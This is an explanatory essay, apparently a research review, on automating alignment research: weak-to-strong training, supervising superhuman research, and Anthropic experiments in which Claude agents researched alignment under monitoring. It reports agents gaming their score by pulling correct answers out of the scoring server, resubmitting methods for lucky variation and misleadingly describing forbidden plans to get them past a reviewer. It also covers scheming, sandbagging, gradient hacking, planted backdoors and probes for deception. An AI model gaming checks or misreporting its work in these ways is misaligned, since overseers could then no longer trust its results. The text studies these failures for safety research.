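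The estimates already allow for splitting the gap into smaller steps, much as in bootstrapping, with each overseen model becoming the next overseer. Every step must succeed, so if each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, the overall chance is 51%. Smaller steps can still be better than one large one because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own level. A single step appeared to work best in games where the opponent would have the advantage even at equal ability.

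The percentages are rough because they depend on the fitted lines and assume that the steps are independent, which they may not be if models share blind spots. The opponents misled because they were prompted to, and role-playing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The general pattern is more credible than any single figure, and it matches Yang and colleagues' finding that a wider gap makes the supervisor's position worse.

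### Can deception be treated as a separate problem?

One could reply that weak-to-strong experiments were never meant to deal with deception. A model with no hidden objective may still copy its supervisor's errors or fail to work out what people want, and that problem needs solving even if no model ever schemes. If other researchers find ways to detect or prevent scheming, the two solutions can be combined. Bowkis and colleagues similarly treat sabotage by a scheming agent and honest but undetected errors as different ways for automated alignment research to fail, and argue that the errors alone could be disastrous.

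This is a good reply to the concern about scheming. A training method that draws out more of an honest model's ability is useful even if another model might resist it. Greenblatt and colleagues used the same sort of training to recover part of a locked model's ability, which suggests that such methods may even help against some kinds of sandbagging.

Setting misleading answers aside while studying weak supervision works less well for models that learn to please the judge. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the weak supervision itself caused the misleading answers, so researchers can't study the two separately. They would have to let the supervisor grade the student's own answers, repeat the training, and measure whether the supervisor's errors increase, which standard weak-to-strong experiments don't do.

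The reply also depends on people being able to detect deception without being able to judge the work itself. Researchers usually test detectors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, because they then know the correct result. Wen and colleagues tested one such detector, a probe, which scored 99.3% at picking out the flawed programs of a model trained this way, on a scale where 50% is chance. The probe did little better than chance on the programs of their own RLHF-trained model.

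The probe may have failed because the model did not represent its wrong answers as wrong, in which case there was no lie to detect. That would be less worrying as a sign of hidden intent, but the people approving the answers would be just as misled. This possibility also means that a detector's success on deception researchers introduced deliberately is weak evidence of how well it will work on deception that arises on its own.

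Checking a model before training isn't enough either, because training on flawed approval can make it misleading. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people first confirm that the initial AI agent isn't scheming, and that agent then helps to produce the evidence about its successor. From then on, detecting deception is part of the research that people have to supervise. If they can't judge that research, they can't rely on it to show that the next agent is honest.

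## Can tasks with known answers stand in for research that nobody can check?

Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments both need an answer key, so researchers use problems that people have already solved. This makes the experiments easier than supervising superhuman research, because the strong model's training data may include the solutions and researchers can keep adjusting a method until its scores improve.

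### Answers the model may have seen

Burns and colleagues call the first problem pretraining leakage. Their GPT-4 models' pretraining text very probably included science questions much like those in SciQ, along with people's answers. A student model trained on thousands of correct answers has already received some of the supervision the experiment is supposed to withhold.

If no person knows something, a model could not have learned it this way. The model might learn it through reinforcement learning, or from patterns in data that nobody has described, and might never have seen it written out as an answer to a question. Burns and colleagues expect such latent knowledge to be harder to draw out, which would make their results too optimistic. They suspect that leakage inflates the results of prompting even more than those of training, since a prompt works best when it resembles text the model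 has already seen.

The researchers tested part of this worry with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used DINO models, which learn to tell pictures apart without any labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on each DINO model's internal representation to predict those labels. They tested these classifiers on another 10,000 photographs. The table gives accuracy and PGR in per cent.

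| Student | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42 |

So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen leaked answers. The stronger student gained more points but recovered a smaller share of its gap, as in chess.

However, this test hid the knowledge only from the model, since people can see what a photograph shows. Pictures of the same kind of object also tend to look alike, so a model that groups similar pictures has done much of the sorting before it sees a label. Good and bad safety experiments may be harder to group this way. A harder test would need a subject in which a model knows more than people do and later measurements can show who was right.

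### Choosing a method without the answers

Burns and colleagues kept some tasks out of development, which guards against choosing a method that scored well by luck. Suppose researchers try twelve methods that have no effect, and chance varies each measured score with a standard deviation of about 3 points. On average, the best of the twelve will look about 5 points better than it is. Testing it on fresh tasks would reveal this, but only because those tasks have known answers too.

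Supervisors of superhuman research will have no known answers to test against, but Burns and colleagues suggest some signs of success that don't require them. The student should sometimes disagree with its supervisor, it should answer consistently when someone rephrases a question, and drawing out the right answers should not require changing the model much. These signs could rule out some bad students, but a student that had learned to report what people believe might also answer consistently. Burns and colleagues also leave open whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's error without labels.

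### Crisp and fuzzy research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of alignment research has no known answers to check against. They borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, who worked on the original weak-to-strong experiments. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the answer. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may disagree.

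Researchers who want to make a model more capable usually get clear feedback. They train it, score it on a benchmark, change something and try again. Alignment researchers can measure only substitutes for what they most want to know, and they can judge only roughly how much these substitutes reveal.

Where human judgement is systematically flawed, agents trained on it learn the same errors, and reviewers who share the bias approve them. Bowkis and colleagues call this an output-level failure, meaning a single piece of research is wrong and nobody notices.

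Tasks that look crisp also require such judgements. An agent searching for ways to make a model misbehave, for example, has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and which results to report. In the early stages of automation, people would still choose the measures and draw the conclusions. Later, agents would devise their own measures, as people devised PGR, and a flaw in one of these would affect every study that tried to improve scores on it.

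The exam questions and language tasks in most of the experiments are at the crisp end of this scale. The preference data in the original weak-to-strong study is fuzzier, because people often disagree about which of two replies is better. It also gave by far the lowest PGR with plain training when the two models were similar in size. One dataset isn't enough to establish a pattern, and the preference task differed from the others in several ways, but the low PGR is a reason not to assume that results on exam questions will carry over.

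### Results that share an assumption

Even when every paper is sound, a supervisor can reach a wrong overall safety assessment by combining the papers incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure. In the earlier example, ten favourable papers left the probability of scheming at about 9% because they all shared an assumption that had a 10% chance of being false.

More papers of the same kind would hardly help, since even a hundred would leave the probability at about 9%. But suppose somebody tests the assumption itself and reduces its chance of being false from 10% to 1%. The original ten papers then bring the probability of scheming down to about 1.1%. With an initial probability of 50% and a large number of favourable papers, the result is roughly:

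probability of scheming = s ÷ (1 + s)

Here s is the chance that the shared assumption is false. The number of papers no longer appears, and the assessment now depends almost entirely on s. None of the papers measured s, so somebody has to estimate it by judgement. A supervisor who estimates 1% when 10% would be reasonable will report a risk about nine times too low.

Real evidence would be more interdependent than this. The agents that produce it may share weights and training data, its reviewers may share biases, and the studies may share methods. Checking papers in pairs can miss dependencies that involve three or more. If you toss two fair coins and note whether they match, for example, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training (gradient hacking), all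 the papers that assumed it couldn't would fail together.

A supervisor could ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, but would then have to trust its choice. Safety engineers sometimes draw Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These help with dependencies that somebody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues think existing scalable oversight methods don't solve the problem. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, which holds if every step does, but it provides no rule for combining overlapping probabilities. Some steps would also be fuzzy, such as judging how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about the next real model.

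Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments usually score one question at a time, so a supervisor can do well in them without having to judge how much two pieces of research support each other.

### How well supported is the argument?

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch. Some of these reasons are better supported than others.

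The best-supported reason is that training on human approval leaves behind the errors people miss. In the RLHF experiments on reading and programming, people approved a larger share of the model's wrong answers after training than before, though they worked under time limits. There is also good evidence that AI systems repeat one another's mistakes, since models that answer a question wrongly often choose the same wrong answer. But this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and forecasts, not from research tasks. A third reason is that people may check less carefully when there is more to review. To support this, Bowkis and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

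They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore wouldn't think to look for. Their main example, the badly named test file, is invented. But they cite evidence that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could also recognise a test from details no reviewer would check. Some unfamiliar mistakes, though, may be so strange that reviewers notice them at once. The remaining reason, that future research may rest on arguments people can't follow, is a prediction that evidence from today's models can do little to confirm or refute.

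Today's models produce flawed work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell their results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger, harder tasks. This is one researcher's experience, though test results from Anthropic and OpenAI are consistent with it. But somebody caught all these errors, so we can't use them to work out how many others went unnoticed.

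The premise that people judge research badly rests mainly on the history of science. Bowkis and colleagues use physicists' belief in the aether to argue that physics succeeded more because experiments exposed mistakes than because physicists had good judgement. This correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and they expect it to work even worse in alignment research, where testing a conclusion may be dangerous.

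This last step is an analogy, and some people reject it. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, one reader argues that developers can learn from repeated failures, as engineers learn from collapsed bridges. Hubinger replies that a misaligned model could be used to design its successor and pass its goals on, in which case the failure would do its damage before anyone learned from it.

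His reply depends on a model that sabotages research, a case that Bowkis and colleagues set aside. Their argument assumes only a mistake that stays hidden until the stakes are high. So far, developers have mostly learned from failures that people could recognise. Leike, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

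The argument therefore gives good reasons to expect some undetected errors in automated research, but no estimate of how many there would be or how often they would change a safety assessment.

### Is checking research easier than doing it?

People can often recognise good work that they could not produce. If this holds for research, people might be able to supervise agents that are better researchers than they are. Leike argued this in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he worked at OpenAI. The alternative was to trust a model to generalise to work that nobody evaluates, which he compared to "flying blind".

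Many everyday examples support the claim that evaluating something is easier than producing it. Comparing two phones is easier than building one, and football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* extends the claim to academic research, including alignment research.

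His main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 in total. Yet the committees made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of the papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite the same kind of experiment, which NeurIPS ran in 2014 and 2021, as evidence that peer review is a weak measure of quality. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

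Suppose two committees review the same papers and each accepts a quarter of them. If both decided at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of the papers, mostly by rejecting the same ones. If they actually agree on 77%, they disagree on 23%, so each accepts 11.5% of the papers against the other's decision. That is nearly half of the papers it accepts. The reviewers do detect something about quality, but much less than 77% agreement suggests.

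Agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right, either. Two committees with the same misconception will agree about papers that share it, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. That task requires only the reviewers' approval, whereas a safety assessment has to be correct.

Work may also be easier to check than to produce and still be too hard to check. Checking a proof may take a tenth of the skill needed to find it and still be beyond the person who has to check it. People may also be able to check only part of what they care about. For example, a visitor can tell in a minute whether a website works, but not whether it has a security flaw.

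Defenders of Leike's view can reasonably reply to the website example that a security flaw is hard to find, but others can usually confirm it once somebody points it out. People could therefore have one AI system search another's work for flaws and then judge only the flaws it reports. This is the idea behind AI critiques and debate. It works well for showing that something is wrong, but a safety assessment needs assurance that no serious flaw remains, and the method is less good at providing that. An empty list of flaws may mean only that the critic missed them, and two similar models may miss the same ones.

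Leike himself names two situations in which checking may be much harder. The first is when the work is designed to deceive. Someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will find nothing wrong with the code. The second is when people can't safely try out the work. If a program might be dangerous to run, writing a new one could be easier than proving the old one harmless.

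His answer to such cases is to reject whatever can't be checked. He imagines an AI system that writes code relying on its hunch that a large number is prime. If the system can't supply evidence, people throw the code away, even though the hunch may be right. This rule discards some good work, but it is sensible when it's obvious that evidence is missing. It does not protect against a report that appears to contain all the necessary evidence, like the one whose test could never have detected scheming.

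Leike also points out that if good alignment research were no easier to recognise than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. Bowkis and colleagues could accept this, since they think human research suffers from the same flaws to a lesser degree. They would then disagree with Leike about how fast checking gets harder as researchers become more capable than their reviewers, and exam questions can't settle that.

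### Experiments closer to real research

To study the problem directly, researchers need tasks that resemble uncheckable research but have known answers for scoring. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources. One is research that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, which is sandwiching with research in place of exam questions. The other is completed research whose results became known only after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model can't have read the answers, so this removes most pretraining leakage.

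If experts provide the answers, the experiment can test how well non-experts cope with their own ignorance, but not what happens when the experts are wrong. Using completed research instead favours questions that somebody managed to settle, which are probably easier to check than open ones. Researchers could partly correct for this by choosing findings that a field accepted and later abandoned. This might require models with older training cutoffs, which Bowkis and colleagues suggest using anyway because more research has been completed since those dates.

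Kirgis and colleagues ran an experiment close to a combination of the two. They took the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of credit for using the model. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

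The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults. During the work, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This partly supports Leike, because AI systems could recognise flaws that the agents failed to fix.

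However, the reviewers who decided the outcome had spent months on the same questions, so they were about as well prepared as reviewers could be. They also knew that an AI agent had written the papers. The papers were plainly bad, whereas the worrying case is a bad paper that looks good. Two papers are too few for firm conclusions, and newer models may do better. A natural next step would be to give such papers to non-experts with AI help and see whether they reach the same verdict as the expert reviewers. That would be a real sandwiching experiment on research, and it would become more informative as the agents' papers improved.

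Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent trained to predict the results of safety experiments might also get better at harder judgements, such as whether a model will scheme. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model could predict results in AI research more generally. Each of the 1,585 test questions involved choosing which of two research ideas had worked better, using ideas from papers published after the model's cutoff. On language-processing research, a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 that could also search for papers was right 64.4% of the time. Human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

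Expert opinion would have been almost useless as a training signal on this task, and the model learned from the recorded results of experiments instead. That is encouraging where experiments provide such results, but less so for safety questions that no experiment can settle, where expert opinion may be the only training signal.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) created new results by running the experiments themselves. AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, and five models predicted how each change would affect the score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that the actual results accounted for about half of the variation in them. All five models underestimated large effects.

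Performance also varied widely between competitions. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. Some of this variation may be chance, since each competition had only about 34 changes. But all eight were the same general kind of task, with a numerical score. If skill at prediction carries over so unevenly among them, we can't assume it will carry over to judging whether a model is scheming.

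Neither prediction study put a person in charge of a model, and neither required anyone to combine related results. Bowkis and colleagues propose two experiments that would require combining results. In the first, researchers could ask agents for the probabilities of events that depend on one another, wait for the outcomes, and check whether the agents had allowed for the connections. In the second, an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to read. Another agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research using only the new studies. A high score would show that the new studies were faithful to the original research, including any mistake that ran throughout it.

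They also suggest having one team plant errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The first team knows where the errors are, so the experiment has an answer key even if the papers deal with open questions. The experiment could measure how often the second team misses a flaw in a single paper and how often it misses a faulty assumption shared by ten papers. The measured rates would probably be too low, because the first team can only plant errors that it or its AI systems have thought of.

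## What happened when people supervised AI agents doing alignment research?

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which people supervised AI agents doing research on weak-to-strong training. The agents looked for better ways to train a strong student on a weak supervisor's labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call such an agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR). A computer could score every method by the share of the performance gap it recovered (PGR), so nobody had to rely on judgement alone to decide whether a method worked.

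### Nine agents and a score

The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to choose the better of two chat replies, as in Burns and colleagues' preference task.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days on four known methods. They trained the student on all the weak labels, on only the most confident ones, and on labels drawn from the student itself. They also trained it to write critiques that would help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23.

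Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a store of code. The researchers kept the correct labels out of these workspaces, but an agent could send its student's predictions to a server and get a PGR back. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

The agents had some advantages in this comparison. They could invent methods, whereas the two researchers tuned existing ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in only about 110 hours. The agents could also check their score as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, in effect made the test questions part of the tuning. The 0.97 score is therefore probably too high. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the best method also did well on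 math problems that the agents hadn't used to develop it.

### What the agents found

Several of the agents' methods let the student's own knowledge outweigh the supervisor's labels, as the confidence loss does. Wen and colleagues describe five methods in detail. The best, which had a PGR of 0.93, works as follows.

1. It searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. This needs no labels, because the method looks for a pattern whose verdict reverses when the two replies swap places.
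2. It compares the pattern's verdicts with the weak labels, which settles which end of the pattern means "better". The student then trains mainly on the examples where the two agree.
3. It tries small random changes to the student and favours those that make its answers confident and independent of the order of the replies.
4. It does this for 16 copies of the student and combines their answers.

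Much of this training rewards the student for agreeing with itself. That works only if the student's most consistent opinion is the true one.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak label as evidence of varying quality. It prompts the untrained student to compare each pair of replies, using several wordings and both orders, and estimates how reliable the supervisor is on examples of that kind. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's answers with the supervisor's label. Suppose the student gives a 70% chance that reply A is better, but the supervisor's label favors B. If the supervisor is right in 60% of such cases, the chance that A is better falls only to about 61%. If the supervisor is right in 90% of them, it falls to about 21%. The method trains the student on these estimates, then updates them using the trained student's answers.

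A much simpler method reached 0.68. It trained the student first on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about and then on all of them.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. The researchers could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, with the code score still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

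They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes this as the effect vanishing. That is a fair warning against trusting the 0.97 figure, but one trial of one method is little evidence about the other methods.

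The trial probably didn't test the best method, either. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the Bayesian method with the PGR of 0.78. They think it failed because Sonnet 4's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They asked the model only for a one-letter answer, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out more of its knowledge. If so, the failure was one of elicitation, but they haven't tested this explanation.

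### What the supervisors did

The researchers chose the problem and the measure, then gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples. These starting points helped a good deal. Without them, the agents converged on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own answers, and reached a PGR less than three times the human baseline.

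More detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. When left alone, the agents ran small tests first, but they rushed from planning to full experiments when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also gave poor results, because many that looked sound did not work.

The harder part of the supervisors' job was finding out how the agents had earned their scores. Besides the agent that told the student to pick the most common answer on mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues found several other ways of gaming the measure:

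- On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked, so neither the supervisor nor the student had to judge anything.
- They worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and which models' solutions were usually right.
- They trained many copies of a student with different random starting values, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would change its prediction on a single question and resubmit everything else unchanged. If the PGR went up, the new answer was correct. Agents first picked out the questions they were least sure of, so as to gain the most from this.

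The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work, because the agents rationed their submissions under looser limits.

The researchers had set aside harder mathematics and coding problems to expose cheating, but these did not catch all of it, because methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on them too. To catch a shortcut such as choosing the most common answer, somebody had to read the method and notice that it ignored the weak supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and concludes that people must inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. The methods in this experiment were easy enough to follow, and Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing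 them would have. This supports Leike's claim that research is easier to check than to do, although the checkers also had a score to start from.

### Alien science

Both accounts of the experiment warn that automated research could become "alien science", meaning results that people can no longer interpret or verify. Rewarding an agent only for its score does not favor methods that people understand. Wen and colleagues expect methods that people can't understand to appear eventually, and Anthropic adds that the ideas could be corrupted in ways that are hard to catch.

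The strangest method so far, overlap density, keeps only the half of the weak labels that best fit which examples the student treats as similar. For instance, a label scores well if similar examples have the same label. This resembles the theory that a student corrects wrong labels because neighbouring examples are labelled correctly, but overlap density discards suspicious labels before training. Its PGR was 0.75.

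People could use a method without understanding it if they had a reliable score, but understanding matters more when they need to know where the method will stop working. The researchers could explain why their second-best method failed on code because they knew it depended on the untrained student's answers. Without knowing this, they would have had to test the method on every new task, which isn't possible for tasks without known answers.

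Wen and colleagues suggest legibility training, which would train agents to produce methods that people can follow. This would presumably require rating how clear each method is. If people gave the ratings, legibility training could have the same problem as RLHF, where training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the agents problems closer to what safety teams work on. The agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to make small language models less prone to ten bad behaviours, including deception, flattering agreement with the user (sycophancy), inventing facts, revealing private information and complying with disguised harmful requests.

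For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared review of published research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

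The score for a benchmark resembles PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect score:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these figures, so agents couldn't do well by improving on a single benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that gains nothing on one of them scores zero.

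According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For every behaviour, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually did well in Petri, which tests models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These checks make the results more convincing than the PGR of 0.97 was by itself. But Petri is also an imperfect substitute for real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

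The first version had a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version attributes the decision to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. That is more accurate, since fallible people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers. It is also consistent with the point by Bowkis and colleagues that somebody still has to judge how much can be inferred about a future model from a score.

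### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human baseline came from 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven behaviours. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas faithfully and scored them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

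However, the researchers got only one attempt and never saw a score, so they could not fix an idea that nearly worked. The agents' best result was picked from about 150 methods with noisy scores, so some of their lead must be luck. On three of the seven behaviours, every human idea either gained nothing overall or failed the check on the model's other abilities. A researcher might have fixed such problems on a second attempt. Chen and colleagues treat the results as evidence for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. In their view, people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

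Anthropic's headline figures also overstate the agents' advantage over humans. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

The researchers also tested whether people's ideas were useful starting points by giving 30 runs a human idea and letting another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem. They also note that the test doesn't show whether human ideas help, because all the runs began with the same review of human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. In a single trial without the review, the agents closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29% with it.

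This reliance on published work may also explain why varied starting points mattered so much in April but not in August, when the agents had a survey of methods to choose from. A survey would help less with a problem nobody had written about.

### Keeping watch on 1,601 methods

The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning the experiments. So Chen and colleagues required an agent to write a short paper before each experiment, explaining the method, its purpose and its training data. The agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the results, so it couldn't invent a better justification for a success. A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for rule violations, and another monitor checked that the paper matched the code.

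This is a practical response to the worry about alien science because it leaves a record that a person can read, though there is no guarantee that anyone will. The same model also wrote and checked the code, and the evidence on shared errors gives some reason to expect it to miss the same problems in both roles.

After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 also searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Some cases fell into more than one category:

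- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score.
- In 10, it built training data to imitate a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by describing it misleadingly.

Only the resubmissions ever helped, and only one cheating entry reached the top three for its behaviour. Chen and colleagues excluded these cases from their reported methods.

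The monitor confirmed cheating in 2.4% of cases, but the true share could be higher. Because some agents described their intentions openly in their reasoning, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but it warns that the monitor might not do so with future models. An agent that concealed its intentions would be harder to catch.

### A weaker Claude improves a stronger one

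Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model try to improve its successor, which is closer to the arrangement developers may eventually depend on. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten behaviours together, as measured by Petri, without making any of them significantly worse.

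In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

Coming so close with so few examples is impressive, but the two models weren't necessarily about equally safe. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the ten behaviours in the test, while Anthropic's own training has to address many others. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that the finding doesn't apply directly to alignment as a whole.

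The two models were also very close in ability. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, and Opus 4.8 scored 158. Sonnet 5 also didn't have to recognise good behaviour unaided, because Petri scored every attempt. So the experiment is good evidence that a slightly weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one, but not that a model could supervise a much stronger one without a trusted test.

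### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens when no program can score the work. They class the April experiment with other research on verifiable tasks, in which an agent doesn't have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing or what evidence would settle a question. In their own study, which they call a shadow evaluation, agents wrote about the same questions as two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers rejected the agents' work. One question was about the structure of a language model's personas and how to control them. The other, less related to alignment, was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

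The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. They then left the agents alone until they reviewed the papers. The organisers stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The agents' first hypotheses were good and resembled ideas that the authors had tried early on, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. The other tested several ways of detecting unfamiliar data, found that none worked, and concluded that no working method existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

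Claude Opus 4.8 did the research both in this study and in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, so differences between the tasks probably explain much of the difference in outcomes. When agents could see from a benchmark after half an hour whether a method had worked, they could abandon bad ideas and build on good ones. Without a benchmark, they had to judge for themselves whether the idea was bad or the test was flawed. But the studies also used different software and different standards of success, and a publishable paper is a more demanding standard than a better benchmark score.

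AI reviewers were only a partial substitute for a score. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The stricter reviews mixed serious criticisms with many minor ones. The human reviewers could tell which flaws were fatal, but the agents gave them all much the same weight.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of the kind seen in the April experiment. Both agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. Some subagents invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught all five instances that the researchers found. A few collaborators, however, thought that settling so early for a negative result was similar to gaming the task.

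Twelve collaborators made predictions beforehand. They correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. Nearly all also expected engineering problems that the agents couldn't solve, and a majority expected the agents to select favourable results, but neither happened. In April, none of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat. Supervisors who prepare only for the failures they expect may therefore miss others.

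Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted its results. They have published the reviews and some of the agents' work so that other experts can judge it.

### Deciding what to measure

After the April experiment, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from ideas to evaluation. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that automated researchers could also help with evaluation, by testing and improving methods such as scalable oversight. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well an agent designs evaluations with and without human help.

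Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 built benchmarks for AI research agents. It wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds, using other models' results and criticism from AI judges. A good benchmark had to be hard for the models and pass five quality checks, since an agent could otherwise make a benchmark hard by making it impossible.

With no human direction, the agent built a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%, leaving almost nothing to measure. A researcher then asked in one sentence for a benchmark on whether an author's reply resolves a peer reviewer's criticism, and Opus 5 scored 83%. When the researcher wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, Opus 5 scored 66%. In a separate test, human advice given halfway through the work also helped.

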